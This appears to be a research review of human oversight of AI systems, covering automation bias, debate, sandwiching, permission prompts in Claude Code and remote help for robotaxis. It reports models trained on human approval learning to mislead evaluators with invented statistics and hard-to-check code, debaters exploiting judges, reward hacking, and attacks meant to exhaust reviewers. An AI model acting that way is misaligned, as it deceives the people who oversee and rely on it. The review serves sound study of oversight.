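| Experiment | Source of the help |
|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, kart game | A person |
| Ross and colleagues, Super Mario Bros. | A planning program |
| Kelly and colleagues, driving | Human driving |
| Hoque and colleagues, robot fleet | Ten people |
| Luo and colleagues, assembly and handling | Human operators |
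| Amin and colleagues, boxes | Human operators |
| *Q-OIL*, simulated robots | Eight people |
| Qu and colleagues, mathematics | Solutions written in advance |
| *Reuse your FLOPs*, hard problems | The model's own earlier solutions |
| Wang, He and Lu, training | Text from a set of questions and answers |
| Wang, He and Lu, Minecraft tests | Ten people |

Using a stored solution takes no one's time, so a program can try many hints for each problem and discard those that don't work. A robot operator has to judge the situation and act within seconds, and the results in *Q-OIL* suggest that even people used to controlling robots often choose no better than the robot. The gains from stored hints are therefore a poor guide to what a model would learn from people helping it live. Several of these studies also used people with relevant experience, including the Minecraft players and the participants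 in *Q-OIL*, so less experienced helpers might achieve less.

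## Experiments with people as advisers and checkers

Someone supervising a robot can usually see when it is stuck, but a wrong diagnosis from an AI system looks much like a right one. To check an AI system's answers, a person needs their own evidence and has to trust it over the system's. Several experiments have tested whether people manage this, and others have tested whether people can judge work they could not have done themselves.

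### A diagnostic system that starts to fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians respond when an AI system becomes less reliable during use (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Each of 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from the system. The instructions gave the system's accuracy as 96 percent, but it was right on 90 percent of the first ten sounds, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

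Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to answer on their own first and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to keep people thinking for themselves. The first answers also showed how well this second group did without help.

In the first block of ten, participants' final answers were right about 81 percent of the time, so they would have done better by following every recommendation. In the other three blocks, they did better than the system but worse than people judging alone. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' 58 percent accuracy means they agreed with the system in about 42 percent of cases. The accuracy of people judging alone did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness is unlikely to explain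 the decline.

Making people judge before they saw the recommendation, a method called cognitive forcing, did not help. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in one block could be due to chance, but the result does not support cognitive forcing as a safeguard.

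Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. The early stages were hard to detect because ten cases are too few to show the decline reliably. For example, a physician who is right 75 percent of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the system's, should disagree with it on about three sounds in ten when its accuracy is 90 percent and on four or five when its accuracy is 60 percent. A hospital that compared 1,000 cases would expect about 300 disagreements with the working system and 450 with the failing one, a difference that is easy to spot. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers should share the job of monitoring.

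The same calculation gives seven or eight disagreements in the last block, which should have been easy to notice. But a physician who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system can also conclude that the mistakes are their own. Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers over the four blocks, even though those answers were no less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues offer self-doubt as an explanation tentatively, because they did not set out to test it.

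Participants could replay each sound as often as they liked, so they had time to check. But they had no training in monitoring the system and apparently never learned the correct answers. Eighteen were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, although experience made no difference to the results. A real system would be unlikely to go from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower or more uneven failure could be harder to notice.

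### Feedback on every patient

Physicians might do better if they could see the result of each decision. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. According to an AI system, 30 were highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 were less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

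The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

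| Drug | Patients' label | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, and as a result six or seven fewer patients recovered per physician. Their decisions also made the labels look accurate. Because they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with 14 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. A physician who compared these totals would have thought the AI system was right. Comparing only the treated patients exposes the error, because about 70 percent of them recovered in both groups.

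In the second experiment, the physicians rated the drug 20 points more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. Misleading totals cannot explain this difference, because about 21 patients in each group recovered whatever the physicians did.

The AI system probably did not cause the whole error, though. Physicians gave the useless drug a rating of 47 even for patients the system predicted would respond poorly. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The same researchers had earlier found this pattern among members of the public when the labels were not attributed to AI. The newer experiments had no comparison group without AI labels, so they show that physicians can trust a label over the evidence, but not that AI labels mislead more than other labels.

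Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians' behaviour may have been partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the system might be untested, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Still, the first group rated the system's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after seeing 60 outcomes that contradicted it. Doctors in a clinic know far more about each patient, but they seldom get such prompt feedback.

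### When people and AI systems do better together

Both of those experiments used AI systems that were wrong by design. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

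The combinations of people and AI systems did better than people alone (g = 0.64). The table compares the combinations with either the people alone or the AI system alone, whichever did better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better alone | +0.46 |
| AI system better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

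Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that illustrates the split. It used the same design for two tasks, identifying birds in photographs and detecting fake hotel reviews, with an AI system that was 73 percent accurate on each. People identified 81 percent of the birds correctly alone and 90 percent with the system's help. They classified 55 percent of the reviews correctly alone and 69 percent with help, so they would have done better to accept all the system's answers.

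If people's errors were independent of the system's, the person, the system or both would have been right on about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. The bird-watchers came close to that limit because they usually knew which answer to believe. With the reviews, people often overruled the system when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

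The heart-sound experiment seems to contradict this, because the failing system's advice made participants worse even though they were better than the system. But advice that is 73 percent accurate can still be useful, unlike advice that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than a coin toss. The physicians also had reason to overrate the system because they thought it was 96 percent accurate. Being better than the AI system may help people only if they realise that they are.

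Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Again, combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI system working alone, so there is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

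As AI systems improve, there will be more tasks that the system does better alone, and giving a person the final say on those tasks will tend to lower average accuracy. A person had the final say in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI systems did separate parts of the work, though this was a correlation and those experiments may have differed in other ways. Systems that learn to defer, described earlier, divide the work in a similar way by deciding which cases go to the expert.

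Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a checker's value. A doctor who wrongly overrules ten harmless recommendations and stops one fatal prescription reduces the number of correct decisions but may do more good than harm. Neither analysis weighs errors by their consequences.

### Testing oversight with a known answer

Scalable oversight research studies methods that let people supervise systems more capable than they are. These methods are hard to test in practice, because if nobody knows the right answer, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental design with three parts.

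1. The researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without any help from the experts.
3. The experts check the results at the end.

The non-experts represent humanity supervising a stronger system, and the experts can judge whether they succeed. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. They could ask a chatbot anything.

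| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, even though the model alone did better than people alone. The opposite usually happened in the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Being able to question the model probably helped. Participants asked it to quote the passage that supported its answer, then searched the story for the quotation. On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. They also learned to trust the model more on facts than on arithmetic.

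The participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which methods of questioning worked. Someone supervising a system on an unsolved problem would not have that feedback. The results in the table also come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group because their scores without the model, 84 and 89 percent, were too high for non-experts. That was sensible for this design, but it removed the people whom the model was most likely to mislead into changing right answers.

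Help from the model also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, when the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time. The participants sometimes accepted false statements because these sounded plausible and they had no way to check them.

### Training a model to win approval

The model in that experiment had not learned to fool its checkers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model on the approval of people like those checkers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lang and colleagues had proved that such training can reward an agent for hiding its errors from someone who sees only part of its work. In Wen and Zhong's study, people could see all of the model's work but had little time to check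 it.

The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, a reward model scored the answers. It was fitted either to people's general preferences between chatbots' answers or to their judgements on this task. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. Thirty-five paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluations covered 250 story questions and 250 programming questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

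Training made people approve the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly any more accurate.

| Task | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward from judgements on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
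| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Guessing would give the wrong verdict half the time, so in one case the evaluators did worse than guessing. They tried at least as hard after the training as before it. Those judging stories used the full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained models made errors harder to find. They supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations, and their arguments were more consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed all the tests the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's. The student still accepted the trained model's program, while the untrained model's failed the first test.

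The shop manager's five sample baskets would have the same weakness. If developers trained the checkout agent to pass that kind of test, it could learn to price simple baskets correctly and get the rest wrong.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. Evaluators also had only three minutes for a 5,000-word story, and with an hour they might have caught most errors. But developers often collect feedback from people who spend only a minute or so on each answer, so the time limit was not unrealistic for training.

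### People judging a debate

Debate is based on the idea that if one AI system can mislead a rushed judge, a second might point out the errors. The theorems about debate assume a judge who can settle the last small dispute. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, and debate helped people most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions that people already had mistaken beliefs about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific developments such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it only funded research and decided that such flights were not viable.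 Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to pick the second, which is false.

Each judge chose one of two statements, rated their confidence, and read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one statement. The debate had three rounds of up to 100 words per side, after which the judge chose again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the statements, which could be true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. A third group read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic.

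| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the debate on the same question, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. If the 23 who switched had been a random selection of the judges, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, so the debates did help judges reach it. The improvement was statistically significant even after correcting for the number of tests. In consultancy, about as many judges switched to the wrong answer as to the right one, yet judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

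Accuracy was still modest after the debate. Fifty-three of the 92 judges were right, and tossing coins would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. Part of the gain reflects the debate group's starting accuracy, which was well below the consultancy group's. Among people who held the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20 percent to only 44 percent.

The test with a related question matters because a debate that teaches people something should help them with more than the point in dispute. Those judges were right 58.4 percent of the time (plausible range 49 to 67 percent), which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take the similar scores in the two debate conditions as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

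Combining judges raised accuracy further. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, and accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. They formed these groups after collecting the data, so the members never met. Actual discussion in small groups added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate.

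The five experiments with people, including the group discussions, had 507 participants in total, but each condition had far fewer. Participants came from an online platform, had no training as judges and were not allowed to look anything up, so they could compare two short arguments but not check facts. No outside specialist verified the statements either. An official with a day to spend and access to a library might do much better, but might also face questions where the evidence is far harder to interpret.

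### AI systems judging a debate

Human judges are expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. The table shows results for judges that were not first told to adopt a belief.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
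| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant. The loss for Gemma, a small model, was also significant. Most of the AI judges were still far more accurate than the people, before and after the debate. Their training data probably included many of these facts, so they had less room to improve.

The researchers also instructed models to begin with a true or false general belief, to match the human judges more closely. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved significantly, by 7 and 10 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and with a false belief its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent. It is hard to draw conclusions about changing a mind from these results, because a model told to hold a view may just be following instructions.

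In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered AI judges were more likely to give up a correct answer (26 percent) than to switch from a wrong answer to the correct one (18 percent). Forcing the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Panels of different models did not show this bias towards the wrong answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and found clear benefits for weaker AI judges. One model proposed a solution, a critic free to agree or disagree assessed it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The study again compared this setup with a single model defending its own answer.

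The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores low. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
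| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. When gpt-oss-20B judged a single model's defence, it checked the work in 82 percent of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what the critic said. This resembles automation bias, in which people accept an available opinion instead of checking for themselves.

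Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. But with different instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to 7.3 points, and five pairs of models are too few to establish the conditions firmly.

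The two studies differ in what a judge could check. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, a judge could verify a critic's counterexample without trusting the critic, because a program either handles a given input or fails on it. The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues could not verify whether the United States had banned supersonic flights. Carro and colleagues also required debaters to defend assigned positions, while Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a correct solution.

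Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further and let both models change their positions. The models look for the exact point on which they disagree, called the crux, and try to settle it together. On difficult expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were 62.1 percent accurate with this method and 49.2 percent accurate with ordinary debate.

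The judge may contribute little to this gain. If the two models end up agreeing, the judge normally accepts their answer, and Jiang and colleagues prove that the result then depends mainly on the models. The method also assumes that the models are honest. If both had the same mistaken belief, or a shared reason to hide something, they could agree on a wrong answer and the judge would have no dispute to examine.

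Some researchers have begun to use debate in training. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another study that year, training on debates made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Debate therefore does not remove the problem that Wen and colleagues found.

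### How oversight changes as the gap grows

A stronger AI system can write answers that are harder to fault, but it can also be a better critic. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated which effect is larger by treating oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Both have Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9 percent of the available points.

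Engels and colleagues used these contests to model a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They estimated the following success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

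The rates fall further as the systems being overseen become stronger. Debate does far better than the other games, but a method that fails almost half the time could not be the only safeguard on anything important. The figures come from curves fitted to AI players, and they depend on the assumption that skill at oversight rises steadily with general ability between a lower and an upper limit. People may not fit these curves, because a person can know a lot about one subject and little about another.

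The general trend is still a reason to be cautious about the positive results with people. Participants in the sandwiching experiment questioned a 2022 chatbot that often contradicted itself, and they caught many of its errors by looking for contradictions. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be harder to find this way.

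## Records from AI systems in everyday use

Records of everyday use show how often AI agents ask for help and how people respond when they have their own jobs to finish and nobody has written down the right answers in advance. In an experiment, by contrast, people usually have one task and know that someone is watching how they do it.

### When Claude Code asks and when people interrupt it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, some from Claude Code and some from software that other companies had built on the models. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify them.

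In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. According to a summary of the study reposted by CFA UK, on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The table gives the five most common reasons for the agent's questions and for people's interruptions.

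| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
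| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Claude Code most often stops to ask the user to make a choice. That choice often depends on what the user prefers, so more research by the agent might not settle it. The most common type of user interruption is more worrying, because it occurs when the agent is carrying on without information that the user has. This accounts for about a third of interruptions. In some of these cases, the user was probably answering a question that Claude Code should have asked.

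Experienced users more often let Claude Code run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

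That is plausible, since someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked the tool may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Many interruptions are also unrelated to safety, as the table shows.

In software built by other companies, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. Of all actions in the sample of nearly a million, 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

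### Why a count of questions is not enough

Researchers had a list of every gap in HiL-Bench's tasks, so they could count the ones an agent missed. Nobody has such a list for ordinary work. Suppose 10 percent of simple tasks and 60 percent of complex ones contain a gap that only the user can fill, and an agent asks a question in 10 percent of the simple tasks and 20 percent of the complex ones. It asks twice as often in complex tasks, but it asks nothing in at least two-thirds of the complex tasks that contain a gap. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a mode for planning before acting may affect how often it asks.

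A company's records of its own product call for further caution because the company chooses what to measure and publish, and it benefits if the product looks safe. Anthropic's staff, for example, intervened 5.4 times per session on average in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent would explain both changes, but interventions would also fall if the staff had stopped looking closely, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. The data also cover only one company's models. Claude Code's users mostly write software, which they can test by running it, while a lawyer or doctor may have no such quick check.

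### What the user's expertise changes

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand rather than their programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow and notice when it breaks one.

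An instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, while one from an expert led to about twelve. The table compares how their sessions ended, adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests. A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts.

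| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

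These figures support the view that a user's knowledge still matters when the agent does most of the work, but the method probably exaggerates the effect. Claude rated expertise partly by what the user asked it to verify. Someone who asks for tests therefore looks more expert, and their session is also more likely to contain the passing tests that count as verified success. Claude also considered whether the user corrected it or it corrected the user, and a session that is going badly may make anyone look like a novice. The first problem affects the gap in partial success less, though Claude judged partial success too.

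### Approving one command after another

Experienced users may have good reason to stop approving every step. Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. Permission prompts can interrupt them dozens of times a day over commands that are nearly always harmless, whereas a plan gives them one substantial decision to make.

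Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test how well people review such prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They showed the same commands to auto mode, a program that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The published totals break down as follows.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
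|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6 percent, so the human check would have added almost nothing. The testers caught about 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed, which suggests that people also found these hard to catch.

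Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached more prompts. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

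The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, a safeguard that does not depend on anyone paying attention.

Records from real use are consistent with the experiment. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different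 work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this loss of attention "approval fatigue". An attacker could exploit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison of two hypothetical systems. The first asks about every action, and a dangerous command arrives after 50 prompts, when the reviewer catches 5 percent of such commands. The second asks only about actions it considers risky, so its reviewer is still fresh and catches 17 percent of the dangerous commands they see. The second system is safer if it flags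 at least 30 percent of dangerous commands, because 30 percent of 17 percent is about 5 percent.

### How many agents one person can supervise

The reviewer's time also limits oversight. In the expertise study, Claude wrote about 2,400 words per turn. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about ten minutes for each turn, so they could read only six turns an hour across all their agents, with no time left to check any of them.

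Suppose instead that the person only answers questions. Each agent asks three an hour, at random moments, and a question takes two minutes on average to understand and answer. If the agents do other work while they wait, a standard queueing formula gives the average time until an answer as 2/(1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the share of the hour the person spends answering.

| Agents | Minutes spent answering per hour | Average time until an answer |
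|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.2 minutes |
| 5 | 30 | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 48 | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 54 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 60 | Keeps growing |

Adding a ninth agent doubles the wait for all of them. Answering faster would shorten it, and a person who spent 20 seconds on each question could in principle handle nearly 60 agents. This would look efficient in a log of response times, even if the person had stopped thinking about the questions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this state "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

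### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, employs remote assistance agents who answer questions from its driverless cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, the agents do not watch the cars continuously or drive them. A car sends a request when it needs information, and its software can use or reject the reply. Some staff in the United States could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo told Congress in a letter that this had happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

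In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often their cars needed help, and none would tell them. Waymo's 70 agents provide about 700,000 minutes of staff time a week, and its cars provide over 400,000 rides, so the average ride can involve at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. The real figure is presumably lower, because agents need some spare time to answer promptly.

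According to the Markey report, a message takes about 150 milliseconds each way between a Waymo car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for agents abroad, who make up half the workforce. These delays matter far more for remote driving than for answering a question from a car that has already stopped.

Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 miles per hour. Electrek (2026) reports three crashes with a remote operator in control. In July 2025, a Tesla would not move forward, so the employee monitoring it from inside asked for support. The remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, a remote operator drove another Tesla into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. The third crash was in Houston. We can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how many takeovers went well, but the first two cases show that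 takeovers are themselves risky, because the operator has to understand the scene through cameras before steering.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

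All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This car had asked because it was unsure, so it may have had little reason to reject the answer. It could have required stronger evidence to move than to stay put, since waiting needlessly would have delayed it by a minute or so and passing the bus could have killed a child.

The agent was in Michigan, so the use of staff abroad does not explain the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and the published account does not show what the agent could see.

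### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

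In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, not all at dark traffic lights. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

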